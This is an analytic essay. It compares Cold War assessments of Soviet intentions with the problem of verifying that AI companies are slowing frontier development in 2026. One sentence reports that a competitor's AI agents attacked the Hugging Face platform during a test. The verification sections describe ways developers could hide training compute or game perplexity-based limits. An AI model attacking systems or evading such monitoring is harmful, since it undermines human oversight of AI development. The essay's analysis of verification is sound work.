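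Kydd's theory does not explain why people choose different values for these probabilities. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo looked for an answer in archival records and interviews for her book *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). One of her cases was the Reagan administration's view of Soviet intentions from 1985 to 1988. She compared three explanations: that observers respond to changes in an adversary's military strength, that they respond to other actions a hostile state would hesitate to take, or that they notice different evidence depending on their beliefs, experience and jobs. She found the most support for the last, which she calls selective attention.

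Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, gave weight to major Soviet concessions such as the withdrawal from Afghanistan. They also relied on personal impressions. Reagan met Gorbachev at four summits and came to regard him as a friend. He privately gave Gorbachev the names of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was impressed when they began to receive permission. This was a very small concession, but Reagan had asked for it himself and could see the result.

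Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary until November 1987, knew about the same public events and did not change his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". Yarhi-Milo offers several possible reasons: Weinberger had begun with more hostile views, had spent less time with Soviet leaders, and thought Gorbachev's commitment to communism mattered more than anything Gorbachev did. Weinberger's private papers were still classified when she wrote, so she relied on his memoirs and interviews.

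Intelligence agencies paid more attention to weapons. Yarhi-Milo argues that this is partly because of the work they do. Armies live in known garrisons and have to exercise, so agencies can track them for years and become expert at counting them. When asked about intentions, analysts use the evidence they know best. From 1985 to 1987 the agencies concluded that Gorbachev wanted better relations to reduce American pressure and preserve Soviet power in the long run, which is close to the breathing-space view.

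Her explanation fits those years better than the spring of 1989. In February, before any of the six tank divisions had left, the agencies changed their forecast for the Soviet army because of Gorbachev's announcements and the state of the Soviet economy. In April they argued about ideology and the history of failed reforms, and chose political change in Eastern Europe as the first sign to watch. A habit of counting weapons also doesn't explain why the CIA and the DIA disagreed, since both agencies did it. The DIA's duty to military planners may have made it more careful about forecasts that could leave the Pentagon short of forces.

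Les Aspin, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, proposed a defense budget that did not depend on settling this argument. He wanted the United States to begin with cuts it could quickly reverse, in readiness, operations and maintenance, and to reduce troops and weapons only after it was convinced that Soviet military reform had taken hold. Cutting readiness is normally dangerous because it weakens an army's response to a sudden attack. With several more weeks of warning, NATO could take that risk more safely, and it would still have its divisions and tanks if the pessimists were right.

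## What did later evidence show about Soviet intentions?

Historians could settle part of this argument after 1990, when the united Germany took over the East German army's files and former Soviet officials began to release papers and describe their disputes. The new evidence mostly supports the analysts who thought Gorbachev meant what he said about the Soviet army in Europe. But his generals had worked against him more stubbornly than most outsiders knew, and his government ran a secret biological weapons program throughout this period.

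### The plan to reach France

Before reunification, the East German army systematically destroyed the papers that outsiders could have used to reconstruct its war plans. The West German Defense Ministry still acquired about 25,000 documents, many on exercises and training. The ministry studied them and concluded that the Warsaw Pact had prepared for a rapid attack deep into France. Békés and Kramer (1992) made the study available in English in the *Cold War International History Project Bulletin*.

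After the exercise Soyuz-83, the East German defense minister described a timetable in which four fronts would take Denmark, West Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium and reach the French border by the 13th or 15th day. Two more fronts would then cross France and reach the Spanish border by day 30 or 35. Boll (1994), who drew on extensive interviews, found that Warsaw Pact planners had chosen five axes of attack through West Germany and assigned units to them. He thought this went well beyond ordinary contingency planning.

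The historians Vojtech Mastny and Malcolm Byrne edited a large collection of Warsaw Pact documents. According to the National Security Archive's (2005) summary of their findings, the Pact had long planned to attack Western Europe and to use nuclear weapons first, apparently to forestall an attack by NATO. Soviet leaders may still have thought of such an attack as defense.

East German officers knew that much of the NATO threat in their exercises was invented. Exercise planners added two nonexistent West German corps to give NATO a six-to-one advantage on the approach to Berlin. Their intelligence officers had accurate figures and sometimes objected. According to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans*, the East German secret police obtained the 1981 war plan of an American corps and recognized that it was defensive.

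The West German ministry had a stake in this account, since its minister's foreword credited NATO's firmness with keeping the peace. But the timetable came from East German records, and it confirms that Western governments were right to fear the army Gorbachev inherited.

### When the plans changed

The surviving evidence gives several dates for the turn toward defense:

| Date | Source of evidence | What the Pact planned or practiced |
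|---|---|---|
| 1983 | War plan of the East German 5th Army | A defense and an attack |
| 1984 | Shchit-84, an exercise in Czechoslovakia | Defense in one of five parts, for the first time |
| 1985 | War plan of the 5th Army | Defense only |
| 1985 | Joint exercise for the Pact's most senior staffs | Preparing to defend against an attack |
| 1988 | War plan of the 5th Army | Defense only, with fewer divisions |
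| 1988–89 | Course for senior East German officers | Driving out an invader, then occupying West Germany east of the Rhine |
| September 1989 | Revised orders on defense | The principles of the 1985 exercise |

The best evidence on war plans comes from Lautsch (2021), in *Kämpfen können, um nicht kämpfen zu müssen*. He ran the operations section of the military district that in wartime would have become the 5th Army, at the northern end of the front line. Under the 1983 plan, the army could defend or attack from the same positions. If it attacked, it would pass south of Hamburg and head for the Dutch border, covering 100 to 150 kilometers in the first three days and another 150 in the next three or four. It would cross the Weser and cut off the supplies NATO expected through the port of Bremerhaven.

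In 1985 the planners dropped the attack from the plan. The 5th Army would now fight close to the border and restore it. The defensive half of the plan hardly changed, except that the leading units moved nearer to West Germany. Lautsch points out that work on the new plan began in early 1985, before Gorbachev took office in March.

His account has limits. He reconstructed the maps himself, because the East German copies were destroyed or handed over to the Soviet command, and Moscow has never released the originals. He took part in the planning of 1983 and 1985 but apparently not in 1988. He knew the plan of only one of the eight armies in his front. Secrecy rules forbade officers of different armies to consult one another, so the Soviet tank armies behind the 5th could have kept an offensive task without his knowing.

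Other sources date the shift to defensive planning later. According to the Wilson Center, Pact plans aimed for a breakthrough toward the Rhine until 1987. Heuser's *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s* (1993), which draws on East German archives, found that defensive strategies entered the exercises only gradually under Gorbachev, and against East German opposition. The West German ministry believed that offensive thinking persisted until the end of the decade, basing this largely on what senior officers were still studying in 1988 and 1989.

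These accounts partly describe different things. A general staff can rewrite a war plan in a few months, but changing what it teaches takes longer. The East German officers who wrote the training courses were also among the most reluctant to change. Lautsch recalls that planners had to disguise exercises so that nobody could infer the real plans from them, which makes exercises less certain evidence of those plans.

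Most likely, Soviet planners began to take defense seriously in 1984 or 1985, wrote it into at least one army's war plan in 1985, and extended it to the rest of the Pact between 1987 and 1989. A counteroffensive remained part of the training throughout.

The early start fits the explanation American agencies gave in February 1989, that much of the increase in defensive training was a response to a stronger NATO. Bluth found in newly opened archives that Soviet military leaders thought the conventional balance was moving in the West's favor during the 1980s. Lautsch also points to new American plans for striking deep behind the front, the cost of the war in Afghanistan, and the unrest in Poland. Honecker had also complained about exercises in which his allies gave up 100 to 150 kilometers of East Germany before counterattacking.

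Gorbachev cannot take all the credit for the shift to defensive planning. But the order of events is strong evidence that the 1987 doctrine was not a trick. A government that wanted to fool NATO would have announced a defensive plan and kept an offensive one. At least on the 5th Army's part of the front, the planners had dropped the attack two years before the doctrine was announced, and they had worked hard to hide the change from NATO.

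### What the generals tried to keep

Minutes and memoranda from Moscow show how little the high command wanted the doctrine to affect its forces. According to Kramer, civilian advisers came up with the doctrine, and the General Staff then modified their draft. When the Politburo discussed it on 7 and 8 May 1987, nobody opposed calling it defensive, but they argued over what it would require. The defense minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, insisted that NATO must match any cuts and that the army must keep its ability to destroy an attacker. Gorbachev told another objector that the doctrine was "not just an empty declaration of principles" and had to guide how the army developed.

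Three weeks later a West German, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft from Finland through Soviet air defenses and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the humiliation to force out Sokolov and remove many other senior officers. Yazov, the new defense minister, liked the doctrine no better than Sokolov had, but he could not risk being caught obstructing it in his first months.

In May 1988, a year after the Berlin declaration, Marshal Viktor Kulikov, who commanded the Pact's joint forces, drafted a report for the allied leaders that called for a large increase in airborne forces and stronger chemical warfare troops. Gorbachev's adviser Georgy Shakhnazarov warned him that Western governments would conclude that Moscow opposed any real reduction, whatever it said in public. Gorbachev sent instructions to Yazov, who ordered Kulikov to rewrite the report.

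If Western intelligence had obtained only Kulikov's draft, it would have had excellent evidence that the defensive doctrine was a fraud, but Shakhnazarov's memorandum and Gorbachev's response would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Both the draft and the memorandum were authentic, so an analyst would have had to know whether Kulikov or Shakhnazarov was going to prevail.

The same papers suggest that air assault forces were a good indicator for Western analysts to watch. In December 1986 a Soviet deputy defense minister told Moscow's allies that it planned to station airborne assault forces widely in their countries to make joint offensives "more dynamic". Shakhnazarov also described the missions of airborne forces as mainly offensive. Two years later Gorbachev promised to withdraw air assault units, which his own officers had wanted to expand for offensive operations.

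Kramer found that the Politburo discussed specific numbers for the December 1988 cuts on 10 and 24 November and again on 2 December, whereas Savranskaya and Blanton wrote that Gorbachev never showed it the full figures. If Kramer is right, Gorbachev bypassed the party's leaders less than it once seemed, and the main resistance came from the army. Akhromeyev resigned as chief of the General Staff five days before Gorbachev announced the cuts, and later called Gorbachev's willingness to act without NATO a "betrayal". In February 1989 Gorbachev replaced Kulikov and his chief deputy, who had held the Warsaw Pact's two top commands since 1977.

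The officers said much of this in closed meetings, where they had no foreign audience to deceive, so their anger is good evidence that the cuts hurt.

The decision not to intervene in Eastern Europe was even more revealing. In January 1989 Gorbachev ordered a review of the Soviet Union's promises to defend other governments. On 25 March Yazov, Shevardnadze and a third minister reported that the Soviet Union's treaties with its Warsaw Pact allies covered only attacks from outside and did not oblige it to act in an internal crisis. In early 1989 the Politburo and the Defense Council also endorsed guidelines under which Soviet troops would not intervene even if Communist governments fell.

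American analysts could not have known this when they disagreed that April about whether they were seeing a pause or a lasting change. They had made Soviet tolerance of reform in Eastern Europe the first sign to watch for, and Moscow had already decided to allow such reform. Gorbachev's restraint later that year was therefore more deliberate than it looked from outside, although he did not expect the governments there to fall so quickly.

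One of his aides had suggested telling Washington in confidence, but the three ministers advised against it because the news would leak and the allies would think Moscow was conspiring behind their backs. The Soviet Union therefore kept one of its most important decisions about the use of force secret from the Americans, whom it would have reassured most.

### Sixteen thousand tanks beyond the Urals

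The generals had more success in protecting their equipment. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe did not cover weapons already east of the Urals when governments signed it on 19 November 1990. In the two years before that, the Soviet army moved roughly 57,000 tanks, armored vehicles and guns there, including more than 16,000 tanks. Some Western estimates of the total were above 70,000.

Removing tanks from the treaty zone before signature greatly reduced the number Moscow would have to dispose of under inspection. The CIA had counted about 44,000 Soviet tanks in the zone before Gorbachev's cuts. At signature, Moscow declared about 20,700. The treaty allowed it 13,150, so it would have to dispose of about 7,500. If the army had left all its tanks in place, the number would have been about 30,000. This comparison is rough because the two counts followed different rules.

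Moving the equipment was legal, since the treaty did not yet exist, and it gave NATO more warning of an attack. But it let the Soviet army keep thousands of weapons that the other signatories had expected it to destroy, many of them newer than the ones it was scrapping.

The second dispute was over a plain attempt to escape the treaty's limits. Shortly before the signing, the army transferred three motorized rifle divisions to the navy's coastal defense force. Moscow then argued that the treaty did not cover naval units, so the weapons of these divisions and of its marines should not count. Together these units had 933 tanks, 1,725 armored vehicles and 1,080 guns. All the other signatories rejected this argument, and the United States delayed ratification.

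The two governments reached a settlement in Lisbon on 1 June 1991, and Moscow made its commitments formal in Vienna on 14 June. The divisions could stay in the navy, but the Soviet Union would make equivalent cuts elsewhere to keep its total within the limits. It also promised to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons beyond the Urals, including 6,000 tanks, by the end of 1995. The 14,500 were about a quarter of the weapons it had moved. The promise was political and did not carry the treaty's full inspections. Much of the remaining equipment stood in the open and deteriorated.

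The 933 tanks amounted to about 7 percent of the Soviet limit, too few to threaten NATO. The attempt to keep them brought Moscow six months of suspicion and gained it almost nothing. As in Yazov's exchange of regiments in 1989, the high command accepted the headline number and looked for ways to keep what the wording did not mention. Analysts who expected Gorbachev's policy to hold and his generals to evade it in small ways would have predicted both episodes correctly.

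### The laboratories

The biological weapons program was a more serious deception. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons and then expanded its work on them. Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, an organization set up in the 1970s that presented itself as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Biopreparat and its military counterparts together employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

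In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while visiting Paris. He told British intelligence that the Soviet biological weapons program was far larger than Western governments had thought and that his colleagues were developing antibiotic-resistant plague. That autumn American analysts were confirming that half the tanks Moscow had promised to withdraw from Eastern Europe had left.

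The American and British ambassadors protested in Moscow about the Soviet biological weapons program on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about it, so Gorbachev knew about at least part of the program by then. He may have known much more. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who left for the United States in 1992, later said that Gorbachev had approved its five-year plan in the mid-1980s. Soviet officials continued to deny that they had an offensive program. When American and British specialists visited four sites in January 1991, their hosts insisted that the work was defensive, but the visitors left convinced that it was offensive. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the program in 1992.

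Money explains much of why the Soviet government was honest about its tanks but lied about its laboratories. Gorbachev had told the Politburo in 1986 that he needed arms agreements to cut defense spending and raise living standards. The laboratories cost far less than the army, so closing them would have done little for his reforms.

Gorbachev would also have received no credit for closing the secret weapons program. Western voters could see on television that tanks were leaving East Germany, but they would have learned that the program had ended only if he announced it. As long as nobody defected, it was safer for him to stay silent than to admit that his country had been violating a treaty since the 1970s, just when he was asking the West to trust it to keep new ones.

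Outsiders also had little chance of catching him. Biological weapons work is harder to detect than a tank force, which needs crews, railcars and training grounds. A fermenter that grows anthrax can look like one that makes vaccine, and the 1972 convention gave no one a right to inspect it. Western analysts had suspected violations since Sverdlovsk, but satellites and intercepts had not revealed the scale of the work, and the analysts learned more from one scientist on a business trip than from years of photography.

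War plans, withdrawals and Politburo minutes are strong evidence that Gorbachev was not secretly preparing to invade Western Europe, and the program does not show otherwise. But it does undermine any argument that inferred his general honesty from the tank withdrawals. The previous section's formula for updating a belief about sincerity used a single probability that the leader was sincere. For the Soviet Union in 1989, an analyst needed at least two, for separate issues, and evidence that raised one should have raised the other very little.

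### How reviewers graded the estimates

Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat who had worked on CIA estimates, reviewed the record after the agency declassified much of it. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, he judged that intelligence agencies counted existing Soviet forces well but usually predicted too many future ones. In December 1988, for example, they expected 80 to 120 new Blackjack heavy bombers by the late 1990s, but by August 1991 they had lowered the forecast to about 40 by 2000.

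He was much harder on their treatment of doctrine. In his view, the greatest failing of the estimates from 1987 to 1991 was that they did not give "even cautious recognition" to changes already under way. He offers several examples:

- In November 1987 the agencies wrote that even the most radical reformers would not accept an inferior military position. Gorbachev did so within three years.
- On 1 December 1988, in an estimate on nuclear forces, they wrote that they had not detected changes that clearly showed new security concepts taking hold. Gorbachev announced his cuts six days later.
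- In February 1989 they wrote that the Soviets would remain committed to the offensive. They did not tell readers that the General Staff's confidential journal had instructed officers a year earlier to treat the new doctrine as guidance for operations.
- In the same estimate they raised the possibility that the Pact might start a war from partial mobilization if it saw a chance of decisive success. Garthoff calls this "probably one of the most bizarre estimates in the history of the Cold War".

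In April 1990 the National Intelligence Council acknowledged that evidence of a Soviet reassessment had been mounting in 1986 and 1987. By that reckoning, the formal estimates were about three years late. Garthoff found that the CIA's Soviet analysts had recognized the change well before the estimates reflected it. He blamed the delay on the need for agreement among agencies, which tended to produce vague wording and a dissent. He also blamed Robert Gates, who was more pessimistic than the analysts and often kept their work from reaching the estimates.

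The archives support Garthoff's main complaint, since Soviet planners had changed at least one war plan by 1985. They also support the agencies' judgment that the Soviets preferred the offensive, as a description of what most generals wanted, but the agencies wrongly assumed that the generals would get their way. Kulikov was still insisting on "resolute offensive operations" at the end of 1987, and East German officers were still studying an advance toward the Rhine when the agencies made that judgment.

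Garthoff is also a little unfair about unilateral cuts. He writes that in November 1988 the agencies dismissed anything beyond gestures, but they had discussed a complete withdrawal from Hungary, which would have been much more than a gesture. He was not a neutral judge either, because he had argued in a 1990 book that a revolution in Soviet doctrine was taking place.

Gorbachev had promised to cut the defense budget by 14.2 percent over two years. According to Garthoff, Soviet military spending fell by about 15 percent in 1989 and another 15 percent in 1990, or roughly 28 percent in all. That was about twice the promised cut and more than the DIA's director had thought likely.

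Fischer, of the CIA's history staff, judged the estimates less harshly. He thought they were often right about what would happen but wrong about how long it would take, so that a forecast that looked alarmist could turn out too conservative within six months. Some events happened too fast for the estimates to cover at all, and none in his collection dealt with Soviet acceptance of a united Germany inside NATO.

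Reviewers disagreed about whether agencies should try to judge intentions at all. MacEachin, commenting on Garthoff's paper, called the attempt a trap because nobody could know Soviet intentions or foresee Moscow's internal politics. Yet his own office had made the best forecast of 1988 by asking what Gorbachev needed. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, thought estimates were most useful when they distinguished between what analysts had observed, deduced and assumed. In February 1989, for example, analysts had observed the number of tanks in East Germany but only assumed that the General Staff would keep its preference for attack.

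### What nobody could test

All these verdicts rest on a record that was cut short in 1991. On 18 August a group of senior officials isolated Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, and the next day they announced that they had taken power. Yazov was one of them, and Akhromeyev returned to Moscow to help. The men who had most disliked the cuts came close to regaining control of the army, much as Khrushchev's critics had in 1964. The coup collapsed within three days, and the Soviet Union ended that December.

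If the plotters had won, they could not easily have rebuilt the old threat, because Germany was united, the Warsaw Pact had dissolved on 1 July, and Soviet troops had left Hungary and Czechoslovakia. They might still have refused to ratify the treaty, stopped the withdrawal from eastern Germany or raised military spending. The defensive doctrine had lasted four years under the leader who introduced it, but it was never tested under a successor who wanted to abandon it.

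Later Russian policy is weak evidence of Soviet intentions. In 1993 Russia dropped the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, which Warsaw Pact leaders had repeated in Berlin. But by then Russia's conventional forces were much weaker than NATO's, which gave it a reason to rely on nuclear weapons that Gorbachev's generals had not had.

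## What could outsiders observe if a rival said it was limiting AI development?

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several American AI companies spoke in favor of slower development, and one company said it had begun to slow down. Most of the evidence that could confirm such a statement is inside the company's buildings. A satellite can photograph a data center but not the programs running on its chips.

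### What companies promised in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went furthest. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written by its chief executive and published in September, said that companies should slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable. Amodei was worried because AI was speeding up AI research, and because agents from a competitor, OpenAI, had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that summer. He called his policy "pacing" and said it meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm this, without halting training.

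Amodei wanted every leading company to admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably, but their responses were not binding.

Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. He still considered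 a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He suggested, without promising that OpenAI would do so, that developers adopt common limits and not cross one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

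| Statement | Status | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will not start pretraining its next model until January 2027 | Promise | A large pretraining run before then |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Promise | Internal records of earlier use |
| Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related projects | Action under way | Staff records or employees' accounts |
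| Anthropic will give outside evaluators employee-like access | Promise | Complaints from the evaluators |
| Developers should agree on common limits | Proposal | Nothing, until someone adopts a limit |

Outsiders would struggle to check most of these statements without the company's help. They would also have to agree on what counts as limiting development. Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "no one knows" what pacing means or how to put it into effect. Anthropic's promise about pretraining is fairly precise, but it doesn't cover further training of models the company already has.

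There were detailed plans for governments to limit AI development, but governments had made few comparable promises. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI an extinction risk, proposed that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and banning some research, but neither government had offered to do so.

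Outsiders also had reason to question Anthropic's motives. Karpf pointed out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It completed that sale on 19 November, raising $81 billion. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News. Investors may have been buying for other reasons, but they evidently did not expect the six-week delay to harm the company much.

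### Chips, buildings and electricity

AI models are trained and run on specialized chips, so a company's chip purchases indicate the most computing it could do on its own machines. Analysts can estimate purchases from sellers' accounts, export records and companies' announcements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, draws on public datasets of who owns AI chips and where the largest data centers are.

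Chip purchases are slow to reflect a change of policy. A company that decided to slow AI development would still receive chips it had ordered months earlier, and might need them to serve its customers. A company that wanted to hide a project could rent chips under another name or buy them through intermediaries.

Large data centers are easier to find, because they need land, building permits, power lines and a lot of cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so an analyst who can count the cooling units in a satellite image can estimate how much power the building could use. Utility records or thermal images might show whether the chips are running.

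But a company could change what it was doing completely without changing its electricity bill. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company that slows down by moving its chips to other work:

| Share of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
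| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, the company cuts its capability research by 70 percent but keeps the same share of its chips busy, so an outside observer would see roughly the same power use before and after. The observer would also miss an increase in capability research if the share of busy chips stayed the same.

Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to log and classify every job on their chips, have an independent auditor check the totals, and then publish them. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI ever faster, by a year. They admit that many jobs are hard to classify, since safety research can also make a model more capable.

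Anthropic began publishing something similar in September. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing. Anthropic wrote that it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. Outsiders therefore have a baseline, though Anthropic measured it itself. The company called computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

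Inspectors would have to enter a rival's data centers to properly verify that it was limiting AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that they count the chips in each declared data center and check each chip's unique identifier. It also proposes joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves the building, modeled on the START nuclear arms treaty. The paper estimates that chip counting could be ready in less than a year and entrance monitoring in less than two.

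A chip count would help inspectors catch a company that left jobs out of its logs. From the count, they can work out how many hours of computing are available each month, and the company has to account for all of them. But this works only in buildings the inspectors know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification, so that a cheater would have to defeat more than one. Some rely on the chips' own security features or on devices attached to the chips, and others rely on people, including whistleblowers.

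### How much computing does a strong model need?

Regulators have often used the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model as a sign of how capable, and therefore how risky, the model might be. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Companies rarely publish this number, so outsiders usually have to estimate it from a company's chips and the likely length of the training run.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, revealed on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These included some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

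According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, so a rule based only on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss very capable models. He said reliance on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, even though it expected this to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

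A lower threshold makes hidden training easier to imagine. As a rough calculation, an Nvidia H100, a widely used older AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training:

| Training run | H100 chips needed to finish in about a month | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10,000 | 14 megawatts |

A site that uses 140 megawatts is conspicuous, but 14 megawatts is ordinary for a data center. Newer chips would need less space and power for the same work.

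Small errors in a company's accounts would also matter more. If a company with 100,000 H100s reported that 7 percent of its computing was idle, as in Larsen and Dean's example, that would be about 5 million chip-hours a month. This is enough for a training run of about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, not far below Anthropic's recommended threshold, so an auditor would need to check that the chips reported as idle were not in use.

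backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing. One proposal, Plan A, assumed that developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If much smaller clusters are enough, that assumption fails.

The disclosure leaves more room for monitoring than this suggests. Vladimir Nesov replied on the same page that "most" Claude models could exclude the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, so the best models might still need more than 10²⁶ operations. Many algorithmic improvements also work best in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient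 at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A small developer that copied the technique would gain much less than a large one.

Companies also use far more computing than their final training runs require, because they run experiments and generate data first. Inspectors who look only for one enormous run would miss most of this work. Counting a rival's total chips would still help them judge how much research it could do, but the count is a poor guide to how capable its next model will be.

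### A meter for training

Pachocki's proposal would measure a model's progress more directly, using its pretraining loss. This loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. He expected models to gain major new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity fell to between about 0.68 and 0.70, but did not know what those abilities would be.

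Only the developer can normally measure this, and companies have treated the figures as secret. Even honest figures are hard to compare. Models read text in pieces called tokens, which can be words or parts of words. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12, but one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 15. Their losses per token will be 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026) raised this objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noting that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A single limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they were.

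Loss also misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and successful actions. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used to illustrate the problem. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
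|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concluded that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. He also worried that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be less safe.

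A company could also manipulate the figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, noted that a very capable model could probably do without the letter "Z". A developer could presumably train a model to predict some unimportant kind of text badly, raising its measured loss without making it less useful. They still thought a limit on perplexity would help alongside other measures. Pachocki himself acknowledged that comparing companies and progress outside pretraining were problems, and suggested combining perplexity with other measurements.

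### Learning from a rival's model

A developer can also make a model more capable by distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's outputs. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Its model gains some of the stronger model's abilities. Outsiders who judge by the developer's chip purchases and power use will therefore underestimate what it can achieve, because much of the expensive work took place in someone else's data center.

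Developers often distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. American developers have accused Chinese competitors of doing this. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models.

The best place to look for distillation is the records of the company whose model is being queried. The company can search for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic queries. However, ordinary business customers may do the same, and a careful distiller can spread its queries over many accounts.

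A government that promised not to do large training runs could keep that promise while its companies kept catching up through distillation. But a company that depends heavily on distillation will find it harder to keep improving if the developers it copies slow down. Outsiders who see a rival catching up quickly therefore can't tell whether it is limiting its own development unless they know how much it learned from others.

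### Staff, publications and released models

Moving researchers to other work can be a meaningful sign that a company is limiting AI development, because researchers are scarce and the company gives something up by reassigning them. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the more than 100 employees Anthropic was moving had worked on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). Outsiders could look for such changes in job advertisements, professional profiles and former employees' accounts. They would also need to know how many people stayed and whether the new projects really differed from the old ones.

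Counting researchers will become less informative as AI does more of their work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ABC News, METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. A company could move half its staff off capability research and still speed up if its AI agents more than replaced them. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a 14-day wait that restricts a new model's use in building its successors. Because AI can speed up research, the wait could matter more than its length suggests, but only someone with access to internal records could check whether Anthropic followed it.

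Publications are useful mainly when companies report details they would normally keep secret. Outsiders can infer little from a missing paper, because AI companies already keep much of their work secret for commercial reasons. Silence was more revealing in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly suspected a bomb project.

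Anyone can test a released model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many test results into one index and finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two. A sustained slowdown would eventually show up in such an index, but a six-week one probably would not, because the gaps between releases vary and the scores are uncertain. For example, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4.

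Companies can also keep their strongest models to themselves. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's loss curve included unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. In the week Anthropic announced the delay, someone testing only its public models would have underestimated what the company could do. The November model does not contradict the promise, which concerned the model after it, but the company can use it while it waits.

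### Evaluators inside the company

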